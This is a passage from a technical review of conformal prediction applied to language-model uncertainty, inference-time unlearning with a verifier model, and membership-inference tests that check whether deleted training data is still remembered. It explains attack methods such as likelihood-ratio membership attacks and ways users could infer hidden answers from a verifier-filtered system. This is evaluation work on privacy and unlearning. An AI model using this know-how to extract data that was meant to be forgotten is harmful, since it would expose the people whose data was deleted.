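For multiple-choice questions, the options are the labels and the method is the same. The model gives each option a probability, and one minus the probability of the right option can serve as the nonconformity score, as it can for photographs.

*Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to keep the prediction set from changing when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. The method generates several paraphrases of the question, and a small neural network turns the language model's internal state for each one into probabilities for the answer options. In the simplest version, an option's score is one minus its average probability across the paraphrases. On seven benchmarks with six options per question, the resulting sets were up to two to four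 times smaller than sets built from the model's raw probabilities, and coverage was generally near its target. Most of the reduction came from the small network, while the paraphrases mainly made the sets more stable.

Rewording a question can bring back content that a model was supposed to have forgotten, so an answer missing from the set for one wording may be in the set for another. The small network trains on questions with known answers, so it might learn to read an answer from the internal state of an unlearned model that no longer gives that answer itself. The sets would then reflect what someone can extract from the model, which is a stricter test than checking its outputs.

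The calibration also has to match how the model runs. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) covers eight small language models and four datasets, varying the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and the numerical precision of the weights. Testing only with the calibration settings substantially overstated how reliable the sets would be in use. Anyone who stores an unlearned model at lower precision should therefore recalibrate it before building prediction sets.

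### Sampling answers and removing claims

For free text, *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) builds the set by sampling. The procedure draws one answer at a time and rejects any that the model gives too low a probability or that is too similar to an earlier answer. Sampling stops when a measure of confidence in the whole set is high enough. If each answer had an independent 40% chance of being acceptable, the chance that six answers included at least one acceptable one would be 1 − 0.6⁶, or about 95%. The real chance is unknown and varies by question, so the procedure uses calibration questions to set the thresholds for rejecting answers and stopping.

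Suppose the user allows 10% of sets to lack an acceptable answer, and a candidate setting fails on 4 of 100 calibration questions. If its true failure rate were above 10%, the chance of 4 or fewer failures would be below 2.4%, so the setting passes a test at the 5% level. The user can then be 95% confident, over the draw of the calibration set, that at least 90% of new questions will get a set with an acceptable answer. Testing many settings requires a stricter level, and if no setting passes, the method can abstain.

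An answer is "acceptable" if it passes a check chosen in advance. For trivia questions, Quach and colleagues required an exact match with a reference answer, apart from details such as punctuation. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) warns that looser checks, such as similarity of meaning, may accept incomplete or misleading answers. The guarantee is then weaker evidence that the answers are correct.

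Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, return a single answer with its doubtful claims removed. They split the answer into claims and score each by how many of five further answers to the same question repeat it. They then delete claims that score below a cutoff, which calibration sets high enough that all the remaining claims are correct with the chosen probability. On short biographies by GPT-4, this raised the share of fully correct answers from roughly a quarter to 80%, but removed about half the claims. An answer with no claims left counts as correct, so the guarantee does not ensure that answers are useful.

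Later work extended both ideas. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) applies claim removal to reasoning, where the remaining steps must also be coherent together. According to *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026), other recent methods calibrate when to stop a reasoning model's thinking or reject an agent's sequence of actions.

Removing claims also depends on calibrating with the right model. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that calibrating on claims written by GPT-4 could leave open models' answers less accurate than the target, especially when the target was high. A cutoff calibrated before unlearning could also fail afterwards, because unlearning changes the model.

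### When an interface gives no probabilities

*Unsupervised Conformal Inference* (2025) points out that most users can reach the strongest models only through interfaces that don't provide exact probabilities. Instead, users usually ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears.

In *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings*, Yang and Liu (2025) drew 20 answers per question from six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Average miscoverage stayed within alpha in all eight subject areas they report, and the sets grew as the required coverage rose. Uncertainty computed from the answer counts separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as uncertainty computed from probabilities.

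However, twenty answers are too few to estimate low probabilities precisely. An option with a 5% probability has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of not appearing in 20 draws, in which case it looks the same as an option with zero probability. For an unlearned model, this could make an answer that has only become rare seem to be gone.

In free text, answers that mean the same thing first have to be grouped. *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (2026) describes a score that is lower for answers that are frequent and similar to the most frequent one. In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, Mouzouni (2026) uses the right answer's rank by frequency. If a model answers "43" seven times and "42" three times, and 42 is correct, the score is 2. From these ranks Mouzouni computes a reliability level, the number of the n calibration questions whose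 most frequent answer is right, divided by n + 1. It was 94.6% for GPT-4.1 on school mathematics and 66.5% for the smaller GPT-4.1-nano on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

A set of sampled answers cannot contain the right answer if it never appears among the samples. If this happens for 8% of questions, coverage cannot exceed 92%, whatever alpha the user chooses. Mouzouni found coverage of at least 93% on questions that the models could solve. Successful unlearning would remove the right answers about the forgotten topic from the samples, but training the model to refuse questions about the topic would do the same, so low coverage there does not distinguish between the two.

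### Unlearning with a verifier

In *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026) also sample answers repeatedly, but they stop when an answer hides enough of what the model is meant to forget.

1. A prompt tells a language model to answer a question without revealing anything about a named subject, such as J. K. Rowling.
2. A second model, the verifier, scores the answer from 0 to 10 and explains the score. A 10 means that the answer reveals nothing accurate about the subject.
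3. If the score is at least 9, the user receives the answer.
4. Otherwise the first model tries again, with its earlier answers and the verifier's objections added to the prompt.
5. If no answer passes within T attempts, the user receives the one with the highest score.

The researchers use conformal prediction only to choose T. For each calibration question, they count the attempts needed to reach a score of 9. This count is the nonconformity score, and T is the usual conformal threshold. With 19 calibration questions and an alpha of 0.1, T is the 18th smallest count. If that count is 30, a new question has at least a 90% chance of getting an accepted answer within 30 attempts, by the same ranking argument as for photographs.

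The number of attempts varies widely by question. A Gemma model with 27 billion parameters gave the title of Rowling's first novel for adults on the first attempt and refused on the second. It took 21 attempts when asked for the first Harry Potter book's publication date, and its last answer was that a popular fantasy series for young readers had begun in the second half of the 1990s.

### What the guarantee covers

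The result that Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues prove is

P(the verifier's score is at least 9) ≥ 1 − α.

Like any coverage guarantee, this one holds on average over new questions from the same source as the calibration questions, not for a particular question or person. It also doesn't hold for questions designed to get round the system, because they are not exchangeable with the calibration questions.

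The paper treats a score of at least 9 as revealing nothing, but the verifier's instructions describe scores from 7 to 9 as a minor leak. Even a perfectly accurate verifier can therefore accept an answer that reveals some information, as the Harry Potter answer does.

For a verifier that makes mistakes, the paper has a second result. Let ε be the highest probability that the verifier wrongly accepts or rejects the answer that the system returns. If its errors don't depend on the answer, then

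P(the answer is truly acceptable) ≥ (1 − α)(1 − ε).

When alpha and ε are both 10%, the bound is 81%. To restore a 90% bound when ε is 5%, alpha has to fall to (0.10 − 0.05)/0.95, or about 5.3%. Once ε reaches 10%, no positive alpha gives a 90% bound.

This ε can be much higher than the verifier's error rate on a single attempt, because the system stops at the first answer the verifier accepts. Suppose one attempt in ten is acceptable, and the verifier misjudges 10% of good attempts and 10% of bad ones. It then accepts 9% of all attempts correctly (0.1 × 0.9) and another 9% by mistake (0.9 × 0.1), so half of the accepted answers are bad.

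Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested the bound by randomly reversing 10% of the verifier's verdicts, and the share of truly acceptable answers stayed above the bound. Many questions probably need only a few attempts, which leaves less room for mistaken acceptances. Random errors are also easier to tolerate than those of a verifier that misses the same kind of leak every time.

The verifier has another advantage in these tests because its published prompt includes the correct answer to compare with the one it is checking. An operator would not have a correct answer ready for every question a user might ask. If the subject is confidential, the operator would also have to keep the secret on file to check for it.

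A simpler system might satisfy the same guarantee by replacing any rejected answer with a fixed refusal, which can receive a 10 under the verifier's instructions. Every free-text answer should then pass without a calibrated number of attempts. More helpful answers would not justify repeated attempts, because the goal stated in the verifier's instructions is to be completely uninformative. The paper's baselines do not include a fixed refusal.

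### Benchmarks and results

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used Gemma models with 12 and 27 billion parameters and Gemini 3 Pro as the verifier. They tested three benchmarks:

- RWKU has questions at three levels about 200 famous people or other real-world subjects.
- WPU covers 100 people with Wikipedia pages.
- WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help someone cause harm.

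They calibrated on a tenth of each dataset, with an alpha of 0.1. These are five of the 14 combinations of dataset and model.

| Questions | Model size | Maximum attempts (T) | Average attempts | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKU, level 1 | 12 billion | 47 | 10.2 | 96.4% |
| RWKU, level 2 | 27 billion | 74 | 19.9 | 89.6% |
| WPU | 12 billion | 41 | 10.6 | 89.5% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 12 billion | 100 | 15.5 | 89.6% |
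| WMDP, chemistry | 27 billion | 14 | 3.4 | 80.7% |

Seven of the 14 combinations reached 90% coverage, six came within two points of it, and the larger model on chemistry fell more than nine points short. A small calibration set could explain part of that shortfall. With 40 calibration questions and an alpha of 0.1, the standard deviation of coverage is about 4.6 points.

The paper also describes a stricter calibration, similar to that of Quach and colleagues, which gives the target coverage with high confidence for the calibration set in use but needs more data. The paper's example test, based on Hoeffding's inequality, needs at least 150 calibration questions to give 95% confidence in 90% coverage, even if every question gets an accepted answer.

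The baselines were the model's ordinary answer, the best of ten answers by the verifier's score, and two methods that unlearn by training. These two were gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation, which trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely. The method reduced unlearning errors by up to 93%, but the paper's abstract gives this reduction relative to earlier state-of-the-art methods, while its conclusion gives it relative to ordinary answers. On WPU, the method's score for hiding the forgotten people was up to about 46% better than the best baseline's. Performance on questions the model should still answer was comparable.

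The comparison on RWKU and WPU favours the method. Gemini 3 Pro both decides when the system may stop and grades the final answers, so high grades partly show that the stopping rule worked. Taking the best of ten answers uses the same verifier but allows far fewer attempts than most of the limits in the table. A fairer test would use a different grader and give both approaches the same number of attempts.

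WMDP measures accuracy instead, and lower is better on the dangerous questions. The published prompt allows only the letter of one of four options as an answer, so an acceptable answer is presumably a wrong letter. If so, accepting 90% of answers implies an accuracy of about 10%, while a model guessing with no knowledge would score about 25%. Users who knew how the system worked could then rule out the letter it gave. Image classifiers overshoot in a similar way when they make conspicuously many mistakes on deleted photographs.

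### What it means that the weights are unchanged

The system controls what users see but does not remove any data's influence from the model. Anyone with access to the weights can run the model without the verifier and get the original answers. Prediction sets built from the model's own probabilities under the original prompts would also be unchanged, so a conformal test of the model itself would show no forgetting.

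This is enough when an operator runs the model on its own servers and wants to keep a name or a topic out of the answers. The approach can also be used temporarily during retraining. It needs no access to the original documents, which helps when nobody knows where in the training data a fact came from. It makes the service slower, since the average question in these tests took between 3 and 20 attempts, each with a call to both models.

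Hiding answers is not enough when someone has asked for the influence of their data to be removed, or when the developer publishes the weights. It also would not help with the stolen mathematical solutions in Yoon and colleagues' example, because the model would remain just as good at mathematics.

### Calibration after unlearning

After unlearning with a method that changes its weights, a language model may still seem well calibrated even if its way of answering has become worse. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, which is computed by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size.

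*The Reliability Paradox* (2024) found that a language model can have a low calibration error while relying on shortcuts, which are superficial cues that happen to go with the right answer, rather than on sound rules. In 2026, researchers found that unlearned models can stay well calibrated on average while relying more on such cues.

Suppose a model originally answers 80% of a set of questions correctly, with 80% confidence. After unlearning, it picks whichever option shares the most words with the question, and is right 60% of the time, with 60% confidence. The calibration error is zero in both cases. If someone rewrites the options so that the right one no longer shares the most words with the question, accuracy could drop sharply while confidence stays at 60%.

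Conformal coverage can also fail to reveal this change, because recalibration restores coverage. Larger sets would reflect the lower accuracy, not the new reliance on shared words. To detect that reliance, an evaluator has to change those words while keeping the meaning and compare the answers.

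## Conformal tests of whether an example was in the training data

Conformal prediction can also test whether a model was trained on a particular example. The test ranks the nonconformity score of the example's true label among the scores of examples not used in training. Training on an example tends to lower its score, so an unusually low score is evidence that the model was trained on it. A prediction set, by contrast, excludes labels with unusually high scores.

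### The conformal p-value

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a starting assumption, the null hypothesis, is true. The null hypothesis here is that the model did not train on the example and that the example is exchangeable with n held-out calibration examples. If s is the score of the example's true label, the conformal p-value for low scores is

p_low = (1 + number of calibration scores at or below s) / (n + 1).

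If no scores tie, the numerator is the rank of s among all n + 1 scores, counted from the lowest. Under the null hypothesis every rank is equally likely, by the same argument that proves coverage. For any level t between 0 and 1,

P(p_low ≤ t) = ⌊t(n + 1)⌋ / (n + 1) ≤ t,

where the brackets mean rounding down. An example that the model never saw therefore has at most a 5% chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less. Ties can only raise the p-value, so the bound still holds.

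Counting from the other end gives a test for high scores:

p_high = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above s) / (n + 1).

*ConfHit* (2026) calls the conformal p-value the key concept in deriving prediction sets, and the link takes only a few steps. The set excludes the true label when s is above the threshold, which is the kth smallest calibration score. At least k calibration scores are then below s, so at most n − k are as high as s, and

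p_high ≤ (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1) = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ / (n + 1).

Since p_high is always a multiple of 1/(n + 1), this condition is equivalent to p_high ≤ α. The set therefore excludes the true label exactly when the label fails a test for unusually high scores at level α.

With 99 calibration examples and an alpha of 0.05, k is 95, so the prediction set excludes the true label when at most four calibration scores equal or exceed that label's score. Here are two deleted photographs, one in each tail.

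| | First photograph | Second photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration scores at or below its own | 96 | 1 |
| Calibration scores at or above its own | 3 | 98 |
| p_low | 97/100 = 0.97 | 2/100 = 0.02 |
| p_high | 4/100 = 0.04 | 99/100 = 0.99 |
| True label in the set | No | Yes |

The first photograph fits its label worse than almost any unseen photograph does. The poor fit could be due to chance, or the unlearning method may have pushed the score up, but it isn't evidence that the model retains information about the photograph. The second photograph fits its label better than 98 of the 99 unseen photographs do, which is evidence that the model retains information about it. Its true label is in the prediction set, but this is also true of about 95% of unseen photographs.

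### What coverage can reveal about memory

Coverage of a whole forget set can indirectly show that a model still remembers it, if the prediction sets leave out too few true labels. In Shi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the prediction sets after finetuning contained the true label for 99.4% of the forget set but only 95.1% of the test images. If the model had treated the 5,000 deleted images like unseen ones, about 245 of their prediction sets would have left out the true label. The reported coverage implies that only 30 did. The paper's counts of misclassified images imply at least 80, which is still far too few. A label is left out when its score is too high, so the shortfall suggests that the original training lowered the deleted images' scores and that finetuning did not raise them again. After retraining, the two coverages were almost equal.

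Coverage can also look right when the model remembers most of the forget set. Suppose an unlearning method pushes the true label out of the prediction set for 5% of the deleted images and leaves the rest with the low scores they had after training. Coverage is then 95%, as it should be for a retrained model. Testing the low tail could reveal this, because more than 5% of the deleted images would probably have a p_low of 0.05 or less.

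### Testing many examples at once

A test of 5,000 forgotten images at a level of 0.05 will wrongly flag about 250 of them as remembered by chance. False positives make up a larger share of the flagged examples when few of the candidates were in the training data. In *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give the example of a million candidates, of which 1,000 were in the training data. A test that flags 80% of the training examples and 0.1% of the others will select 800 training examples and about 999 others, so 55.5% of the selection is wrong.

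The false discovery rate is the expected share of selections that are wrong, counted as zero if the test selects nothing. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps this rate at or below a chosen level α. It sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most kα/m, and selects the k examples with the lowest p-values. Here is how it works for five examples and an α of 0.10.

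| Position | p-value | Limit (kα/m) | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.04 | No |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.06 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.08 | No |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.10 | No |

The third example is the last one within its limit, so the procedure selects the first three, even though the second is above its own limit. Testing each example separately at 0.10 would also have selected the fourth.

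The procedure needs a large calibration set when there are many candidates. With 2,000 calibration images, the lowest possible p-value is 1/2,001. For a forget set of 5,000 images and an alpha of 0.05, the limit reaches that value only at the 50th position. The procedure will therefore select either no images or at least 50, even if the model has strongly memorized a few images in the forget set.

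Conformal p-values also depend on one another, because they all use the same calibration set. If its scores happen to be too high, every p_low is too small. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) proves that, despite this dependence, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps the false discovery rate to at most alpha times the share of candidates that are not outliers. Outliers here are new examples that don't come from the same source as the reference data. In membership tests, the training examples are treated as the outliers.

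Other common methods, such as Fisher's test, also fail. Fisher's test combines many p-values to check whether a group contains any outliers, so it would be a natural way to judge a whole forget set. But combining thousands of p-values that are all slightly too small can produce a convincing false alarm. Bates and colleagues showed that with three times as many test examples as calibration examples, a Fisher test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has an actual rate of 20.5%. Their formula gives about 19% for 5,000 forget-set images and 2,000 calibration images. They also derive a correction.

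Like coverage, these guarantees hold on average over calibration sets and may fail for a particular one. Bates and colleagues adjust the p-values so that they are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration examples and a share of 90%, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038.

### Finding training texts in language models

Liu and colleagues apply this approach to lists of candidate texts that a language model may have trained on, such as the works named in a copyright case. The null hypothesis for each text is that it was not in the training data. The score can be any measure that tends to be low for text the model has trained on, such as perplexity, which is low when the model assigns high probability to each next word. The method requires the model's scores for the candidates and for a calibration set of texts known to be unseen. The calibration texts must come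 from the same distribution as the unseen texts among the candidates.

The plain Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is stricter than necessary here. If half the candidates are training texts, a target of 10% holds the false discovery rate to 5%. Liu and colleagues therefore estimate the share of unseen texts and multiply every p-value by it, which lets the procedure select more texts. Their estimate uses the p-values near 1, since training texts rarely have p-values that high. The resulting guarantee is weaker, because their theorem limits the false discovery rate only as the number of candidates grows without bound, while the plain procedure's guarantee holds for any number.

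The method was tested on language models and on models that process both images and text, with results averaged over 1,000 random splits of the data. On WikiMIA, a benchmark of Wikipedia text, its false discovery rate with the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model was 4.94% against a target of 5%, compared with 13.11% for an earlier method. On the same benchmark with GPT-NeoX-20B and a target of 50%, scaling the p-values raised the share of training texts found from 51.8% to 86.2%.

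But a list that may be half wrong is poor evidence in a lawsuit. With a target of 10%, the method found between 0.5% and 5.9% of the 460 training texts among the candidates, or about 2 to 27 texts, depending on the model and the score.

Even these results may not reflect memory. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that benchmarks of this kind take their training texts from before 2017 and their unseen texts from after the start of 2023. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) separated the two groups in WikiMIA without a language model. Their method identified 94.7% of the training texts at a 5% false alarm rate, compared with 43.2% for the best existing attack.

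The false discovery rate stayed under control in the WikiMIA experiment because the calibration texts and the unseen candidates were a random split of the same recent texts. An auditor may not have such a split. Liu and colleagues suggest calibrating on texts written after the model's training data was collected, but an older article that was not in the training data is not exchangeable with those texts. It might get a low p-value just because the training data included more about the events and people of its time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a large difference between the calibration texts and the unseen candidates can invalidate the guarantee on the false discovery rate.

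*FiMMIA* (2025) found severe differences between training and unseen examples in most of the recent text and image benchmarks it checked. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) measured the probability that a membership test ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, on data with and without such differences. The differences changed this probability by up to 0.42, sometimes making a test look better and sometimes worse.

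As Zhang and colleagues suggest, a data owner can ensure exchangeability by hiding a random string in a document before publishing it. The owner then ranks the model's loss on that string among its losses on all the strings that could have been drawn. If there were 1,000 possible strings and the model never trained on the document, the chance that the hidden string's loss is among the ten lowest is at most 1%. The string has to be meaningless so that nobody quotes it elsewhere.

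Liu and colleagues tested models after ordinary training and finetuning, but no unlearned models.

### Membership attacks on image classifiers

Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, do include an unlearned model. Their null hypothesis is again that the example was not in the training data. Their method needs the target model's outputs and an auxiliary dataset from the same source as the private training data. In its main version, it works in four steps:

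1. Train several surrogate models on one part of the auxiliary data, to imitate the target model.
2. Train a classifier to tell the surrogates' outputs for their own training images from their outputs for unseen images.
3. Use this classifier to score the surrogates' outputs for a third group of images, which neither they nor the classifier trained on. These are the calibration scores, and low scores suggest membership.
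4. Score the target model's output for each candidate and compute its p-value.

Zhao and colleagues then adjust the p-values for multiple testing, which selects the same images as the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. They state two guarantees. The probability that an unseen image gets a p-value at or below alpha is at most alpha, and the false discovery rate is at most alpha times the share of unseen images among the candidates.

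Both guarantees assume that the unseen candidates and the calibration images are exchangeable. But the candidates' scores come from the target model and the calibration scores from the surrogates, so unless the surrogates behave like the target, the scores may not be exchangeable even if the images are. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by computing every score with the target model.

One published result suggests that the mismatch matters. On CIFAR-10, with half of the candidates unseen and an alpha of 0.15, the false discovery rate was 0.145, about twice the theorem's bound of 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. Zhao and colleagues regard the observed rate as close to the guarantee because it is below 0.15.

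The method has little effect on accuracy and may improve it slightly. On CIFAR-100, the same attack correctly classified 78.2% of images as members or non-members with the method and 76.8% without it. On Tiny ImageNet, the figures were 71.2% and 69.7%. These differences are not much larger than the variation between runs.

For the unlearning test, Zhao and colleagues used the method of Bourtoule and colleagues, which splits the training data and retrains only the affected part. They report that the share of examples wrongly identified as not unlearned stayed under control at several levels of alpha. This is a useful check on false alarms, because deleted examples are unseen after this kind of retraining. It doesn't show whether the test can detect traces of deleted data left by finetuning or another approximate method. Surrogates trained in the ordinary way might also poorly imitate a model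 whose weights were altered to forget data.

### Why an easy unseen example can look remembered

A p-value limits false alarms on average over examples, not for each example. Suppose 5% of unseen photographs are so clear that every model scores them lower than all the others. A test at the 5% level then has a false alarm rate of 5% overall, but it flags these photographs almost every time, even if no model trained on them.

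An unseen example can look like a training example simply because the data contains many others like it. In *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021) identify this as a main cause of false alarms.

Similar training examples can have the same effect on a smaller scale. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often label unseen neighbours of a training example as training examples. They conclude that attacks can identify a group of similar examples memorised by a model, but not which of them it trained on. If a customer deletes one of several nearly identical photographs, the deleted one may keep a low p-value because of the others. A model retrained without it would give the same result.

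Zhang and colleagues use Harry Potter to illustrate an additional problem with text. A model that never trained on the books would still assign their text a higher probability than the same text with the hero renamed Leo Osborne, because Wikipedia and other sources in its training data mention Harry Potter.

A memorised example can also look ordinary. A model that memorised the CIFAR-10 cat wrongly labelled "truck" might give "truck" a probability of 0.98, which is a score of 0.02. Two of the 19 calibration scores from the earlier example are at or below 0.02, so p_low is 3/20, or 0.15. The test misses the memorised label because many correctly labelled photographs have equally low scores. Attacks calibrated for each example avoid this problem by comparing the model's output on an image with other models' outputs on the same image.

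### What a large p-value means

A large p_low means that the test found no evidence of memory. It does not prove that the model has forgotten the example, because the test may be too weak. Suppose again that training halves a photograph's score, this time from 0.11 to 0.055. With the same 19 calibration scores, p_low falls from 9/20 (0.45) to 6/20 (0.30), which is still too large to show that the model trained on the photograph.

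The test is weaker for some models and datasets than for others. Watson and colleagues measured how often a simple attack based on the loss ranks a random training image above a random unseen one. Chance would give 50%. The attack scored 91.1% for CIFAR-100, 67.6% for CIFAR-10 and 50.5% for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their MNIST model was right about 99% of the time on both training and unseen images. Large p-values for a forget set of MNIST digits would therefore not be evidence of forgetting, since the original model would produce nearly the same p-values.

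If the model treats a random forget set as unseen, the p_low values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about 5% below 0.05 and about 5% above 0.95. A p_low of 0.9 is therefore no better evidence of forgetting than one of 0.5. Too many values near 1 would be a sign that unlearning went too far and the model now treats the forget set as stranger than unseen data.

Positive evidence of forgetting would require the opposite null hypothesis, that the deleted image still looks like training data. An evaluator could calibrate on images from the retain set and count how many have a score at least as high as the deleted image's. A low p-value would mean that the deleted image fits its label worse than nearly all of the retain set. Many forgotten images would not get a low p-value, because models often classify unseen images easily. A method that trains the model on wrong labels could also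 produce low p-values for images that still influence the weights.

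## Other tests of forgetting and what they detect

A conformal p-value compares a deleted photograph's score with the scores of other photographs under a single model. Some membership attacks instead compare one photograph's score across many models. In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, Hayes and colleagues adapted one of these attacks to unlearning, and it identified more deleted images than the simple attacks researchers usually run.

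### One photograph under many models

The attacker first trains a large number of models in the same way as the model under attack. Some of them train on the photograph and then unlearn it, and the others never see it. Each model gives the photograph's true label a probability p, which the attacker converts to log(p/(1 − p)) to spread out values close to 0 or 1. The attacker then fits a normal (bell-shaped) distribution to each group of models and compares how well the two distributions explain o, the value from the model under attack:

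likelihood ratio = N(o; μ₁, σ₁²) / N(o; μ₀, σ₀²).

Here N is the height of the normal curve at o. The mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ come from the models that unlearned the photograph, and μ₀ and σ₀ come from the models that never saw it. If both cases are equally likely beforehand, a ratio of R gives a probability of R/(R + 1) that the model trained on the photograph. Perfect unlearning would make the two distributions identical, so the ratio would always be 1 and the attacker could only guess.

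Suppose an unlearned model gives a probability of 0.98 to the label "truck" for the mislabelled CIFAR-10 cat, and the same probability to the label "cat" for a clear, correctly labelled picture of a cat. A probability of 0.98 converts to log-odds of 3.9. Suppose also that all the standard deviations are 1.5.

| | Cat labelled "truck" | Clear picture of a cat |
|---|---|---|
| Mean for models that never saw it | −3.0 | 3.6 |
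| Mean for models that unlearned it | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Value from the model under attack | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Likelihood ratio | About 33,000 | 1.02 |
| Probability that the model trained on it | Over 99.99% | 50.4% |

A model that was not trained on the mislabelled cat would be unlikely to label it a truck, so a probability of 0.98 for that label is strong evidence that the model was trained on it. The clear picture's label gets about the same probability whether or not the model was trained on that picture. A conformal test cannot tell the two pictures apart, because the model under attack gives both labels the same probability.

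The likelihood ratio can also detect overshooting, because the two distributions separate again when unlearning pushes the label's probability too low.

### What an average over examples hides

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 models, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images. They then ran an unlearning method on every model with 40 different forget sets, each containing 200 images of one class, which gave 10,240 unlearned models. They used half of these to build the attack and the other half as its targets. For each image, the attack used 128 models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never been trained on it.

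Before unlearning, both this per-example attack and a simple one that applies the same rule to every image were right more than 78% of the time. After unlearning with the two best methods, SCRUB and the sparsity method of Jia and colleagues, the simple attack's accuracy fell below 55%. The per-example attack's advantage over guessing was two to three times larger. If the simple attack were right 54% of the time, the stronger one would be right about 58% to 62% of the time. The two attacks ranked the methods in a similar order, so a simple attack that takes little compute may be good enough for choosing between methods, even though it overstates how well they protect people.

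Average accuracy, even for the stronger attack, can obscure the risk to particular people. Suppose an attacker identifies 10 of 100 deleted photographs with certainty and can only guess about the other 90. The average accuracy is 55%, which looks close to perfect forgetting, but the people in those ten photographs have no protection. In the experiments, every method made some deleted images easier to identify than before unlearning. Many retained images also became easier to identify, including nearly 70% of those tested after NegGrad+, and coverage of the forget set does not measure this risk to people whose photographs stayed in the training data.

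The result for a single image also varies between runs. Hayes and colleagues made 100 unlearned models that differed only in the order of the training data, and examined one deleted image that the attack usually identified easily. For ten of the models, the attack wrongly classified the image as never having been in the training data.

They found even weaker protection in a language model. They finetuned Google's PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 that they later tried to remove, which were random strings, invented private details and false answers. When they unlearned by further training on the remaining examples, the attack stayed at least 80% accurate except on the random strings. The random strings were hardest to detect after two passes over the data. With more passes, the model's loss on them rose so high that the attack could identify them again.

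Hayes and colleagues then stopped unlearning each random string as soon as its probability had fallen to the average for models that never saw it. The attack was still right more than 75% of the time, because unlearning the remaining strings kept lowering the probabilities of those already finished.

### The cost of comparing models

The attack's 256 trainings and 10,240 unlearning runs would take one machine roughly three weeks at the speeds that Jia and colleagues reported for training and for a fast unlearning method. This estimate is crude because the attack's models trained on only half the data. The same models can test thousands of images, which greatly reduces the time per image. A conformal threshold needs only one model and a single pass over perhaps 2,000 labelled images. The attack also requires similar training data and knowledge of the training and unlearning procedures, which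 a developer has but an outside auditor may not.

If this compute-intensive attack fails, that does not prove the model has forgotten the data, because the attack assumes that the values follow a normal distribution, and they may not. In an artificial example where the values formed two clusters after unlearning, the attack was right about 58% of the time. Fitting a more flexible curve raised this to nearly 80%.

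*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) distinguishes leaking that an example was in the training data from failing to remove the example. The likelihood ratio measures this leakage directly but is only indirect evidence about removal, since it uses one probability and a model could retain other information about the example.

### Altered copies of a deleted image

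An unlearned model can match a retrained one on a deleted photograph but differ on slightly altered copies of it. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, call this residual knowledge when the unlearned model recognises the copies more often. For a photograph x with true label y, they measure it by the ratio

r(x, y) = P(unlearned model labels a copy of x as y) / P(retrained model labels a copy of x as y).

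The copies are random variations within a chosen distance of the original. If the unlearned model is correct on 90 of 100 copies and the retrained model on 60, the ratio is 1.5. Hsu and colleagues treat a ratio above 1 as a privacy risk and one below 1 as more tolerable.

In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, they deleted 2,000 images, half the training images of one class, and made copies of them with faint random noise added. At the highest noise level (0.031, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1), the original model recognised 83% of the copies and the retrained model 73%. Training on the deleted images had therefore made the original model better at recognising near-copies of them, as well as the images themselves. Finetuning on the retain set left this advantage largely in place.

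An average can also hide residual knowledge. After unlearning with noisy gradient descent, which finetunes the model while adding noise to each update, the model recognised only 9% of the copies at the highest noise level, but about 7% of the deleted images still had a ratio above 1. In a smaller experiment with 100 deleted images and another unlearning method, that share was 11% at a noise level of 0.013 and 48% at 0.031.

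These shares probably leave out some of the clearest cases. With no noise, the ratio can exceed 1 only if the unlearned model is right and the retrained model is wrong, which makes the denominator zero. Hsu and colleagues report a share of 0% without noise. But in the smaller experiment, the unlearned model misclassified 7% of the unaltered images and the retrained model 13%, so the unlearned model alone must have been right on at least 6%.

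On the other hand, some of the ratios above 1 may not be due to memory. The retrained model has a ratio of exactly 1 because the paper compares it with itself. A second model retrained from a different random start would presumably recognise more copies of some photographs than the first, and fewer copies of others. We would need its ratios to tell how much of the 7% or the 48% is due to memory, just as we need a retrained model's count to interpret fake forgetting.

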